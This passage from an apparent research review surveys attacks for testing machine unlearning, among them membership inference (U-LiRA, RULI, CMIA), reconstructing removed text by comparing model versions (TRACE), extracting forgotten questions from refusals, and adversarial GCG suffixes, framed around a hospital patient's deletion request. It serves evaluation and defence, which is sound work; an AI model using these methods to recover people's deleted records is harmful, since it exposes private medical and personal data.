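Hayes and colleagues picked the forgotten photographs at random from one class. Naderloui and colleagues object that random records make unlearning look safer than it is, because a model memorises most of its training data only slightly. Their framework, RULI, runs LiRA on ordinary trained models to find vulnerable records, those that LiRA can identify confidently with few false alarms. It then mixes these with other records in the forget set and attacks only the vulnerable ones.

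They measure success by the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. This is the share of removed records that the attack flags when it wrongly flags 1% of unseen records, so random guessing scores 1%. Unlike an average, it shows whether an attacker can be confident about a few people. The table gives their results for SCRUB on CIFAR-10, using their own reimplementation of U-LiRA.

| Attack | Records attacked | Accuracy | True positives at 1% false positives |
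|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, one class | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| RULI | Random, one class | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| U-LiRA | Vulnerable | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| RULI | Vulnerable | 65.5% | 11.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the choice of records. Testing on vulnerable records raises U-LiRA's true positive rate from 1.1% to 8.6%, while replacing U-LiRA with RULI makes a much smaller difference. Against the sparsity method, neither attack had a true positive rate above 1.6%, even on vulnerable records.

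U-LiRA also did worse on random photographs in Naderloui and colleagues' tests than Hayes and colleagues' results suggest. Hayes and colleagues' classifiers reached only 73% accuracy on new photographs, while Naderloui and colleagues' shadow models reached at least 88%. This may explain the difference, because a classifier that generalises better usually reveals less about its training data.

The result can also depend on what else is in the forget set. With one version of gradient ascent, RULI flagged 6% of the vulnerable photographs when the forget set contained nothing else, but 22.8% when it also contained photographs the model had barely memorised. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging each update over a batch corrects the vulnerable photographs too little. With another version the figures were 21% and 18.5%, so the effect does not hold for every version. It would still be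 sensible for the hospital to test Anna's letter in the batch of removals in which it will be processed.

RULI also separates two comparisons that U-LiRA combines. U-LiRA takes its unseen scores from models that never went through unlearning. But unlearning one set of records can shift the scores of records the model never saw, and an outside attacker sees only the unlearned model. RULI's membership test therefore takes unseen scores from models that have unlearned other data. A second test compares unlearned models with retrained ones to check the equivalence claim. Against the sparsity method, the true positive rate was 1.4% on the first test and 23.3% on the second, so the method hides which records it removed but does not produce a model that behaves like a retrained one.

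The retrained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 96% of the vulnerable photographs in the retain set, while the unlearned models averaged only 65%. Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed this loss, because the unlearned models still scored at least 94% on the full retain set.

RULI's highest detection rate comes from text. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models on Wikipedia articles, made them unlearn seven-word sequences, and then attacked 250 removed sequences and 250 unseen ones. When the unlearning method was based on gradient ascent, the attack flagged up to 54% of the removed sequences at a 1% false positive rate, or about 135 correct identifications for two or three false alarms. However, one of the models had only 70 million parameters, and the researchers doubt that attacks on individual records are practical for production-scale language models.

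### Forgetting a whole class

Sometimes the forget set is an entire category, such as every photograph of a car. Evaluators usually check that the classifier no longer answers "car". *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) examines what it answers instead. A classifier that never saw a car in training labels most cars as trucks. If an unlearned classifier avoids "truck" as well as "car", its answers reveal that it was trained on cars.

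Their class membership inference attack (CMIA), presented at ICML 2026, turns this into a test. The evaluator retrains a few models without cars and finds the remaining class that these models most often assign to pictures of cars, in this case trucks. For each model under test, the evaluator trains a small classifier on the model's "truck" score to separate pictures of trucks from pictures of the other remaining classes. The evaluator then runs this classifier on pictures of cars and counts how many it classifies as trucks.

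The figure was 90% for retrained models, 77% for models that had only trained further on the retain set, 10% for SCRUB and 7% for SalUn, which mainly changes the weights most involved in the forget set. The sparsity method's score on a standard membership test, averaged over classes, exactly matched that of retraining, but it scored 14% on CMIA, where retrained models scored 95%.

CMIA applies the same rule to every picture of a car and needs only one retrained model. So a test with one rule for all records can be powerful if it targets a specific behavior of retrained models. However, CMIA tests something narrower than U-LiRA does, namely whether the model was once trained on a class. Learning that a company once trained on cars harms nobody in particular, but learning that a class was used could matter in a face-recognition model where each class is one person.

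Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, TREW, which trains the model to shift probability from the forgotten class towards similar ones. TREW raised the CMIA score for cars to 84%, close to the score for retraining. But U-LiRA still distinguished TREW's models from retrained ones 71% of the time.

### Ranking methods with a cheap attack

A developer who only wants to choose between unlearning methods might not need a compute-intensive attack. Hayes and colleagues found that the methods ranked similarly under the population attack and U-LiRA, even though the population attack made all of them look safer. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this finding to justify using simple attacks when measuring relative improvements.

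Later results make that risky. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, found that methods that withstood the usual simple attack did not necessarily withstand stronger ones. In Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' experiments, SCRUB was among the best methods under U-LiRA and among the worst under CMIA.

The clearest counterexample comes from *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, November 2026), which tests twelve unlearning methods with two attacks. Both attacks use shadow models and a separate rule for each record. The ordinary attack, like LiRA, compares models trained on the record with models trained without it. The other, based on RULI, takes the unlearning into account by comparing models that unlearned the record with models trained without it. The table shows some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10.

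| Model | Ordinary attack | Attack that accounts for unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| RUM | 50.9% | 85.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 51.0% | 87.7% |
| SalUn | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| SCRUB | 52.2% | 68.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 52.4% | 64.5% |

RUM, gradient ascent and SalUn are the three safest of the twelve methods by the first column, but they rank ninth, tenth and last by the second. The scores in the first column are so close together that their order is partly noise, which is another reason not to use them to choose a method. The table also shows that a separate rule for each record is not enough if the attack makes the wrong comparison. An evaluator who tested SalUn with the original LiRA would have passed it, even though SalUn leaves a mark on nearly every photograph.

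The gap was much smaller for text. When GPT-2, a small language model, unlearned passages from Wikipedia, the attack that accounts for unlearning was right 58.4% of the time against SalUn and 51.9% against gradient ascent. These are averages, so a few passages could still be very exposed, like the ones RULI found.

Xiao and colleagues also offer SALA, a defence that can be added to existing methods. It estimates how each record would score in a model that had never seen it, then moves the record's score toward that estimate during unlearning. This is a more careful version of what Hayes and colleagues tried with random strings, and it worked far better. Added to SalUn, it cut the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.4% to 52.2%. The full version needs its own shadow models, but a version that needs less compute, which estimates these scores from a single training run, still cut accuracy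 to 56%. However, SALA adjusts nearly the same score that the attack measures. An adaptive attacker would look for traces elsewhere, such as in the probabilities of the wrong labels, as CMIA does.

### Whether such an attacker is realistic

U-LiRA and RULI assume an attacker who knows the training procedure and the unlearning method, has similar data, and can train dozens or hundreds of shadow models. A stalker or an employer rarely fits that description. Hayes and colleagues concede that the attack "may not be realistic in most settings", but argue that privacy is a worst-case property, so a test should come as close as possible to the best attack. They add that unlearning papers seldom specify an attacker, which leaves no basis for assuming a weak one. Grimes and colleagues add that people without a guarantee care about the worst outcome for themselves, which an average doesn't measure.

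Fu and colleagues distinguish attacks used for evaluation from attacks that demonstrate a practical threat, which answers part of the objection. The hospital already has the training data and code, so running U-LiRA requires no unrealistic knowledge. If the attack fails, that is good evidence that weaker attackers would fail too, but if it succeeds, the hospital still has to ask whether anyone outside could do the same.

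The amount of compute required is a more practical obstacle. Grimes and colleagues estimate that an earlier adaptation of LiRA needs more than 2.5 million unlearning runs per method, though Hayes and colleagues managed with 10,240. RULI needs less compute because each shadow model serves many records. For 1,200 records, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes 36 times as much compute as training one shadow model, compared with 270 times for U-LiRA. When even that is too much, Grimes and colleagues recommend an offline version of LiRA that needs only one unlearning run. It is weaker than the full attack but much stronger than the usual simple one.

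*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) tests the forgotten records as a group by measuring the statistical dependence among them. This test needs no shadow models or other additional training. But the hospital can't learn from a group result whether Anna's letter is the exposed one.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They find that LiRA is weaker than its reputation suggests, even when the attacker has 256 shadow models and data from the same source as the target's. They tested it on ordinary trained models, not unlearned ones, but U-LiRA and RULI inherit much of LiRA's design.

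Their first point is that researchers often attack models that have overfitted, meaning the models are far more confident on training data than on new data. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate was 10.3% against a standard research model. It fell to 2.7% when they used common techniques against overfitting, and to 0.5% when they also started from a model already trained on other images. Accuracy on new photographs did not fall. A hospital should therefore test the model it deploys, since a result from a research model could be too pessimistic. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) notes a related limit, that U-LiRA has little power against simple models whose training has a single best solution, because every unlearning method ends up close to that solution.

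They also object to tests in which half of the candidates are training records. RULI's best result shows why this matters. With 54% true positives and 1% false positives, 98% of the attacker's accusations are correct if half of the candidates are removed records. If only one candidate in a hundred is, the share is

(0.01 × 0.54) / (0.01 × 0.54 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 35%.

A reporter who tests letters from thousands of former patients would be wrong about most of the people flagged, but would do much better with a few letters from patients who remember agreeing to the hospital's research programme. Jebreel and colleagues accept that even an uncertain match can single someone out for further investigation.

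An outside attacker also has to choose a threshold without knowing which records the target model was trained on. When Jebreel and colleagues set the threshold from shadow models alone, the false positive rate became unpredictable. On the CIFAR-10 models protected against overfitting, with training records making up 1% of the candidates, only about two thirds of the records LiRA flagged were training records, on average.

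When they repeated the whole procedure with different random seeds, LiRA flagged a considerably different set of records at very low false positive rates. Rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable, although the top of the ranking from a single run was still unreliable. An evaluator who follows RULI should therefore rank records over several runs before choosing which ones to attack, and add any record whose owner has a particular reason to fear exposure.

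## Testing against someone who holds the earlier model or looks for traces of removal

The extraction and membership tests described so far mostly examine only the unlearned model. An attacker who also has the original model, or saved outputs from it, can compare the two, and the difference points to what the hospital removed.

Suppose someone gives the hospital's model the opening of Anna's letter, up to the diagnosis, and looks at the probabilities for the next word. In this invented example, the original model gives "pneumonia" 30% and "sarcoidosis" 20%. The hospital then retrains without the letter, and the new model gives "pneumonia" 31% and "sarcoidosis" 1%. Someone with only one of the models would guess pneumonia. Someone with both can see that removing the letter made sarcoidosis twenty times less likely and hardly changed pneumonia, so the letter probably said sarcoidosis.

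The hospital used exact unlearning, so the new model satisfies the equivalence claim by definition. But that claim covers only the new model, and this attack compares it with the earlier one. Published tables have the same weakness. If a clinic publishes ten rows and later republishes the file with nine, anyone who kept the first version can find the deleted row.

### From detecting a removal to reconstructing the text

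Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021) with an attack that is still a membership test. As Fu and colleagues describe it, the attack trains a classifier on the probabilities a model gives to a record before and after unlearning, then uses the classifier to predict whether the provider removed that record.

Later attacks recovered the removed content itself. In 2024, Hu and colleagues reconstructed removed images from the difference between an image classifier's weights before and after unlearning. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) presents two attacks for text. One detects a removed text by querying the models from before and after unlearning, and the other reconstructs the text from their weights.

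Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, attacked exact unlearning in language models that generate text. Their attacker has token probabilities from the models before and after the removal, and the beginning of each forgotten text, by default the first half. The attacker generates the continuation one token at a time, favouring tokens that became less probable after the removal, as "sarcoidosis" did. The attack counts as a success only if it reproduces the second half exactly. Merchant and Levy's unlearning method uses the same kind of difference in probabilities in the opposite direction, to remove knowledge from a model.

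Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2, on each benchmark. They then chose 10% of the data as the forget set and repeated the fine-tuning without it, so "retrained" here refers only to fine-tuning, not to the much longer pretraining. The table shows the share of forgotten texts that each attacker completed exactly. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

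| Benchmark and model | Retrained model only | Original model only | Both models | Added by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MUSE*, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% | 12.3 points |
| *MUSE*, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% | 5.4 points |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% | 5.0 points |
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 4.0 points |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% | 12.3 points |
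| WMDP, Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 2.5 points |

Retraining works well against anyone who has only the new model. Against someone who kept the old one, it can't undo the original leak and makes it worse. On *MUSE* with Phi-1.5, an attacker could already extract 10.1% of the texts from the original model, and releasing the retrained model more than doubled that figure. With Llama 2, most of the 43.8% had leaked before anyone removed any data. Wu and colleagues also found that the attacker gains less from comparing the two models when the original has trained for longer. The original then recites more of the texts by itself, which leaves less for the comparison to add.

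The last column may overstate the harm done by the second release, because the attacker with only the original model gets a single greedy continuation and could often extract more by sampling many. But the attacker with both models also makes only one attempt and could improve in the same way. To measure what the second release adds, an evaluator should give both attackers the same number of attempts.

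Knowing half of each text is also a strong assumption. Anna's ex-husband is unlikely to have half of her discharge letter. But he knows her name and date of birth, and medical records often begin with such details in a fixed format. Wu and colleagues make this argument and demonstrate the attack on simulated medical records.

### An attacker who knows nothing about the records

*TRACE* (2026), published in October, drops the assumption that the attacker knows part of the text. The attacker has the weights of both models but no information about the removed records.

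The attack of the same name exploits the embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each token in a language model's vocabulary. When a provider unlearns a text by an approximate method, the update mainly changes the rows for tokens in that text. An attacker who compares the tables from before and after unlearning therefore gets something like a list of the words in the removed records. The attack then assembles these words into sentences and keeps those to which the original model assigns a high probability and the unlearned model a low one.

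The researchers tested it on sentences from the *MUSE* news articles, removing eight at a time from the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. They also tested a weaker attacker who sees token probabilities from both models but not the weights, and so has to search the whole vocabulary. The table shows the share of removed sentences that each attacker recovered word for word.

| Passes over the training data | After NPO, with weights | After NPO, probabilities only | After retraining |
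|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.25% | 27.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 76.25% | 55% | – |
| 6 | 83.75% | 57.5% | – |

Retraining was far safer than NPO against this attack. An approximate update changes the model mainly where the removed text affected it, which leaves clear traces. Retraining also changes the model in many ways unrelated to the removed text, so the traces are harder to find. The attacker in Wu and colleagues' study overcomes this difficulty by starting with half of the text.

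The 5% is only four sentences out of 80 if this test used ten batches of eight, like the main experiment. The researchers don't report how many sentences an attacker could have recovered from the original model alone, so the recovered ones may have leaked before the retraining.

A baseline reported for approximate unlearning ranks sentences only by how natural they are according to the original model. On Llama 2 after NPO, the baseline recovered 37.5% of the *MUSE* sentences and the full attack recovered 95%. But the baseline still starts from the word list, which requires both models, and its score fell to 13.75% for several other unlearning methods even though the original model was the same. Comparing it with the full attack therefore shows how much one step of the attack helps, but doesn't show what the original model leaked by itself.

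The attacker also has to work out which reconstructions are genuine. For each batch of eight removed sentences, the search is meant to produce about twelve distinct texts. At a recovery rate of 51%, these will include around four of the eight sentences. At 5%, an attacker would get one genuine sentence in every two or three batches, among many false ones. The attack could still harm someone if the attacker could check the results.

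Simple defences did little to stop the attack without also weakening the unlearning. Compressing the unlearned Llama 2 model to four bits per weight left exact recovery at 95%. Pruning half of its weights made the reconstructions much worse, but it also made the forgotten sentences more probable again, which partly reversed the unlearning. Adding enough noise to the updates to disrupt the attack also weakened the forgetting. Removing 128 sentences at once instead of eight reduced exact recovery after NPO from 95% to 74%.

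### When an attacker could have both versions

These attacks are most realistic for models with public weights, because anyone who kept the original can compare it with any unlearned version the developer publishes.

A company's engineers, platform operators and auditors may have access to old model versions kept for rollback or debugging. Fu and colleagues name DataRobot and H2O.ai as commercial platforms that support model versioning. An insider who can also read the training data doesn't need an attack, so the risk comes mainly from people who can see the models but not the data.

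*TRACE* also discusses federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant may receive successive versions of the model. If one hospital's deletion is the only change between two versions, any other participant could try to reconstruct what that hospital removed.

An attacker with only API access is in a weaker position, because they need token probabilities from both versions and the provider may have withdrawn the old one. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have saved probabilities from an earlier extraction attempt. Such a log covers only the word sequences the attacker tried, so once the comparison leads to a different word, the old model's probabilities for the new sequence are missing. Saved outputs are therefore much less useful than an old version that is still online.

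Real updates usually change other things too, which makes the comparison noisier. *TRACE* reports that training the unlearned model further on retained data before release reduced how much its attack recovered, though the attack still beat the baseline. A provider may therefore gain some protection by combining deletions with routine updates.

If Anna's hospital has never released the model's weights or token probabilities, the main threats are its staff and anyone who steals its backups. Destroying the old snapshot would remove most of the risk, but the hospital may need the snapshot to prove that it acted on her request. While it still has both models, the hospital can run the attacks itself. It should report the results for the original model alone, the unlearned model alone, and both together.

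### Searching one model for traces of removal

An attacker without the original model can still look for signs of unlearning in the new one. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), originally titled *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues tested whether such an attacker could tell what the provider had removed. They made copies of Llama 2 unlearn a single question and its answer. The attacker gets the unlearned model and a list of questions, and has to pick out the forgotten one without knowing any of the answers.

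Their most successful attack needs access to the model's weights. It measures how much each question would change the model's parameters if training continued, and unlearned questions tend to change them more. The researchers had used LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters that take less computation to train than the whole model, to make the model unlearn each question. The attack therefore compares the change in the adapters with the change in the rest of the model. The table shows how often each attack chose correctly from five questions. Where it gives two figures, the lower one is for the harder of two tests or for a simpler version of the attack.

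| What the attacker uses | Correct choice from five |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% |
| Text of the model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 23% |
| Loss (how improbable the model finds the text) | 15–23% |
| Change in loss since the original model | 49% |
| Gradients over the whole model | 35–41% |
| Gradients in the adapters relative to other layers | 99% |

With 1,000 questions to choose from, the adapter attack was still right 98% of the time. In a further test on 30 models that had unlearned facts about real public figures, it searched 2,878 questions without a short list and identified the forgotten one in 90% of the models.

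The 99% success rate depends on how the provider releases the model. If the provider merges the adapters into the main weights, which is common, an attacker can't measure the two separately. Mou and colleagues expect the attack to work on models unlearned without adapters but did not test this. Their success rate fell to 33% when they used only the gradients outside the adapters. They also trained for 600 passes on one question, which probably left a stronger trace than a typical removal would.

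The attacker in this test also knows that one of the questions was unlearned. The attack ranks the questions and picks the top one, so it would pick one even if the provider had removed none of them. A reporter who doesn't know whether the hospital removed anything would need a false positive rate, which a ranking doesn't provide.

The row for the change in loss shows how much an old snapshot helps. An attack that uses loss alone performs close to guessing. Subtracting the original model's loss, which adjusts for how hard each question already was, raises the success rate to 49% without access to weights.

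### Extracting the forgotten questions from refusals

A chatbot user doesn't see gradients or losses, and GPT-4 did little better than chance when it had only the text of the answers. But the text can reveal more if the unlearning method makes the model refuse to answer. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) used such refusals to find forgotten questions that were not on any list.

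One example is a clinical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers ordinary questions about that patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the link, because the attacker's question already names the treatment.

The attacker sees only text and knows a set of questions that the model still answers. The attacker takes names and question patterns from these questions, tries them in different combinations, and concentrates on the names that trigger unusual refusals. The attacker does not need the original model or any of the forgotten records.

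Au and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on three language models, using three benchmarks. When a model had forgotten material about one target, the attack identified that target in every run. The target was a person or company on some benchmarks and a pair of linked entities on PISTOL.

| Benchmark | Queries allowed | Forgotten questions recovered | Recovered questions that were really forgotten |
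|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 500 | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| PISTOL | 1,000 | 95.4% | 65.8% |
| TOFU | 5,000 | 87.3% | 57.6% |

A language model judged these matches by topic, so "recovered" does not mean recovered word for word. Between a third and two fifths of the questions the attack produced were wrong. That error rate would be a serious problem for a reporter, but less so for a blackmailer or an ex-husband who only wants to know where to look.

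Models that scored well on the usual forgetting tests were still vulnerable to the attack. On PISTOL, models unlearned with NPO gave answers that shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the attack recovered 96% of the questions.

The attack collects names from the questions the model still answers, so it relies on the forgotten person still appearing in other training data. If the hospital removes everything about Anna, her name won't be collected. An attacker who already suspects she was removed can add her name, but the model may then refuse questions about her just as it refuses questions about any stranger. The attack was weakest against refusals like these. The hospital could therefore test whether the model responds to Anna's name as it does to invented names. This test requires neither access to the weights nor an earlier model.

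### Exposing the people who stayed

The person who requests a deletion can also be the attacker. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks a provider to remove some data and queries the model before and after the removal, ostensibly to check that the provider complied but actually to find out whose data is still in the model.

The attack works because unlearning affects retained and unseen records differently. The model has partly memorised the retained records, so its predictions for them stay fairly stable. Its predictions for unseen records depend on what it learned in general, which removing data weakens. When Xue and colleagues removed 5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs from a classifier's training data, unseen photographs were usually affected more than retained ones. A record whose score hardly changes is therefore more likely to have been retained.

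The attacker sees prediction scores, knows the training and unlearning procedures, and has similar data for training shadow models. This is a population attack, so it needs much less computation than U-LiRA.

Fu and colleagues go further and sort records into forgotten, retained and unseen, using one classifier trained on the model's outputs before and after unlearning. They found that running an ordinary membership test on each model and combining the results works poorly. That approach ignores how the two models are related, and its results can even imply that a record was added to the training data during unlearning.

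In one experiment using exact unlearning with the training data split into portions, the classifier put 95.6% of the images in the right group, compared with a third expected from guessing. It also identified retained records up to 22.7% better than the best attack on either model alone. Of the three defences tested, dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, best balanced privacy and accuracy.

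Both studies focus mainly on image classifiers, so their figures may not apply to a large language model. The studies still give the hospital a reason to include retained letters in its before-and-after tests. Giving Anna access to both versions so she can check her deletion may help her find out which of her neighbours were also patients.

### Proving a deletion while hiding it

Anna may reasonably want evidence that the hospital did what she asked. The evidence has to consist of some difference that the removal made, and an attacker might detect the same difference. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, studied this conflict in November. They call a method auditable if the provider can distinguish the records it removed from those it kept by comparing the original model with the unlearned one. Their main measure is the average, over the tokens of an answer,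 of

log p(token, original model) − log p(token, unlearned model).

This gap should be large for removed answers and close to zero for retained ones. Auditability is the AUC of the gap, so a score of 1 means every removed answer has a larger gap than every retained one.

The leakage test assumes an outsider who sees only the deployed model's text. The outsider uses signs such as refusals or repetitive text to tell questions about forgotten people from similar questions about people who were never in the data. The two remaining criteria are how well the method forgets and how much other knowledge it preserves. On TOFU, none of the eleven methods met all four criteria.

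| Method | Auditable | Hidden from outsiders | Forgets | Preserves other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, PDU, UNDIAL | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set, RMU, WGA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SimNPO | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| CEU | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient ascent, SatImp | No | Partly | No | No |

The table leaves open whether one method could meet all four criteria. NPO, PDU and UNDIAL were auditable and hidden, and failed only to retain other knowledge. That failure partly reflects the size of the model, since NPO's score for retained knowledge was 0.22 on a model with three billion parameters and 0.60 on one with eight billion. DPO, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know", also came close, but its refusals revealed that the model had been trained to forget.

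Tiwary and colleagues propose a two-stage fix. The first stage trains the unlearned model until each token of a forgotten answer is, on average, about 400 times less probable than in the original. For two methods that had been hard to audit, this also made the removal much easier for outsiders to detect. The outsider's AUC differed from chance by 0.10 or 0.11 before this stage and by 0.26 to 0.30 after it.

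The second stage hides the gap again. The original model drafts every answer. The system then compares the two models' probabilities and rejects drafts that look like forgotten content. With this filter, the outsider's AUC differed from random guessing by 0.11 to 0.15 for all eleven methods, and auditability was close to perfect. On the *MUSE* news articles, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the filter also blocked answers about similar stories that the model was supposed to keep.

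This method hides the removal from outsiders by keeping the original model in service. Anna's letter would still be in the weights of the model that writes the answers, and the hospital could show her only that a second model assigns it a low probability. That would be hard to call erasure. Anyone who stole the system would also get both snapshots, and the hospital would have deliberately enlarged the difference between them. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights could use this difference to extract the deleted data, and they warn against using the method for open-weight models.

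Even without the filter, a large gap is limited evidence of deletion. It shows that the provider changed the model's response to the requested data, but the content may survive in the internal activations, as it did in the experiments in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. The provider also computes the gap itself, so Anna has to trust the result. To check it, she would need access to both models, which would also let her test other patients' records. The hospital could ask an independent auditor to compare the models confidentially and then destroy the original. That would protect Anna better than keeping the snapshot, but nobody could repeat the audit if she later disputed the result.

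## Comparing with a model that never saw the data

A successful attack can understate forgetting, just as a failed one can overstate it. Suppose an evaluator gets the hospital's unlearned model to name Anna's diagnosis. The model may have guessed it from the illnesses common at her age. The evaluator may have supplied the answer, for instance by adjusting the prompt until the diagnosis appeared. Or the evaluator may have first trained the model on other patients' letters that share a pattern with Anna's, such as coming from a clinic that treats only one illness.

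A model that never saw Anna's letter could give the right answer for the same reasons, so the evaluator should run the same attack on a model retrained without the letter. The excess leakage is the attack's success on the unlearned model minus its success on the retrained one. This subtraction can make a large difference. On TOFU, for example, guessing explained most of what repeated sampling recovered.

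### Probes that carry the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that attacks which seem to recover forgotten knowledge may be putting new information into the model. One experiment used Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known TOFU's invented authors. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each author, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on questions they had held back. Its accuracy on the held-back questions rose significantly. If the model had gone through unlearning, an evaluator would have counted this improvement as recovered memory.

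The reason accuracy rose is less clear. Feng and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations in TOFU, regularities that help a model answer questions about people it has never read about. An invented name might hint at a country of birth. But the training may also have taught a small model how to handle multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues also treat the training and test questions as covering different people, but a random selection of 500 questions would include at least one about roughly 94% of the invented authors. Unless they kept each author's ten questions together, some test questions concerned people the model had just read about. Any of these explanations would justify running a control, but only the first would be a flaw in TOFU.

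A prompt can also carry information. Enhanced GCG is an attack that searches for a string of tokens which, placed before a question, makes the model answer correctly. In an earlier study, a string of 100 tokens, optimised on fewer than ten questions, brought an unlearned model to nearly 55% on the biology questions in WMDP. Feng and colleagues calculate how much information that took. The test has just under 1,300 questions with four options each, and specifying one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the correct answers amount to about

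1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

The model's vocabulary has almost 32,000 tokens, so each token in the string can carry about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000), and 100 tokens can carry about 1,500. The string is therefore long enough to encode every answer the model got right.

It may not have contained them, though. The answers to ten questions amount to only 20 bits, so a search using only those questions would have to get the rest from somewhere else. Enhanced GCG has a possible source, because it also steers the unlearned model's internal activations towards those of the original model, which can still give the answers.

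To show that a prompt can inject knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the biology test until it overfitted. They used seven questions to search for a string on that copy, then gave the string to the base model, which had not had the extra training. The base model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 180 more correct answers. They conclude that the string carried knowledge of the test into the model. But the string might instead have helped the base model use what it already knew or handle the format better. A second string, found in the same way on a copy that had never seen the answers, would have helped separate these explanations.

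Feng and colleagues' other results show that the answer format matters. With an Enhanced GCG string, accuracy was 53.9% when they took the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer itself. After further training, models unlearned with NPO regained the base model's accuracy when they chose a letter, but not when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers. The researchers also searched for short strings that would elicit each answer. By this measure, NPO made the answers slightly harder to elicit as letters but easier to elicit as written text.

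### An injection budget or a control

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. Minimal information injection means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. Downstream task awareness means that a test should cover the ways people will use the model. They want evaluators to disclose an "injection budget", such as the number of bits a prompt can carry, and to report leakage separately for each answer format.

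The first principle helps judge the suffix search that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran on TOFU. At 15 bits a token, their 20-token suffix could carry 300 bits, more than enough to encode an author's name, so the few successes are weak evidence that the model remembered anything.

But minimal injection doesn't deal with guessing. Asking the same question 128 times gives the model nothing beyond the question, yet a model that never saw the data will still produce many right answers. A strict limit on what a probe can add also favours weak probes, and a real attacker has no such limit. With a retrained model as the control, the evaluator can use any probe that the attacker in the specification could use, because both models receive whatever the probe supplies.

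This comparison works only while the control's score stays well below 100%. A prompt that contains the whole answer will succeed on both models, so the excess leakage will be zero even if the unlearned model retains all the data. An attack budget is most useful for preventing this.

The second principle is easier to accept, because the conclusion about NPO changes with the answer format. Each format needs its own control, since a model that never saw the data will get a quarter of four-option questions right by chance but will almost never guess an unusual name.

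### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the forgotten content returns. If the extra training includes the forgotten records, their return is weak evidence that the model had retained them. Two studies from 2024 therefore used related material that left out the answers.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, chose one book by each of ten forgotten TOFU authors and removed every question that mentioned it. They trained the unlearned model on a sample of the remaining questions and then tried to get it to name the missing books. It did so more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after further unlearning. A copy of the model that had never learned about the authors named none of the books after the same training. The criticism therefore doesn't hold for this test, partly because a book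 title is much harder to guess than one of a few options.

They had no such control for hazardous knowledge, because every available version of the model had already learned it. Instead, they checked that the training text contained no direct answers and showed that training on gibberish left accuracy at about 25%, which is chance level. The gibberish result shows that further training alone does not bring the knowledge back, but related text could still teach the model something it can use to work out the answers.

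In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split the forgotten facts into 628 for training and 157 for testing, chosen so that knowing one group would not help anyone guess the other. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after this training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For facts that Llama 3 had learned in its initial training, such as the years of historical events, the rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method that did little damage to other knowledge.

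The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions (an invented figure), a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing and have a recovery rate of 31%. But a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 70%, far too high to be guesswork.

Deeb and Roger did run a control, but on different facts. They invented names and gave each a random birth year. Then they took a model that had never seen these pairs and trained it on some of them. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing, especially since it was the highest of several runs. So learning some of the birth years did not teach the model the others.

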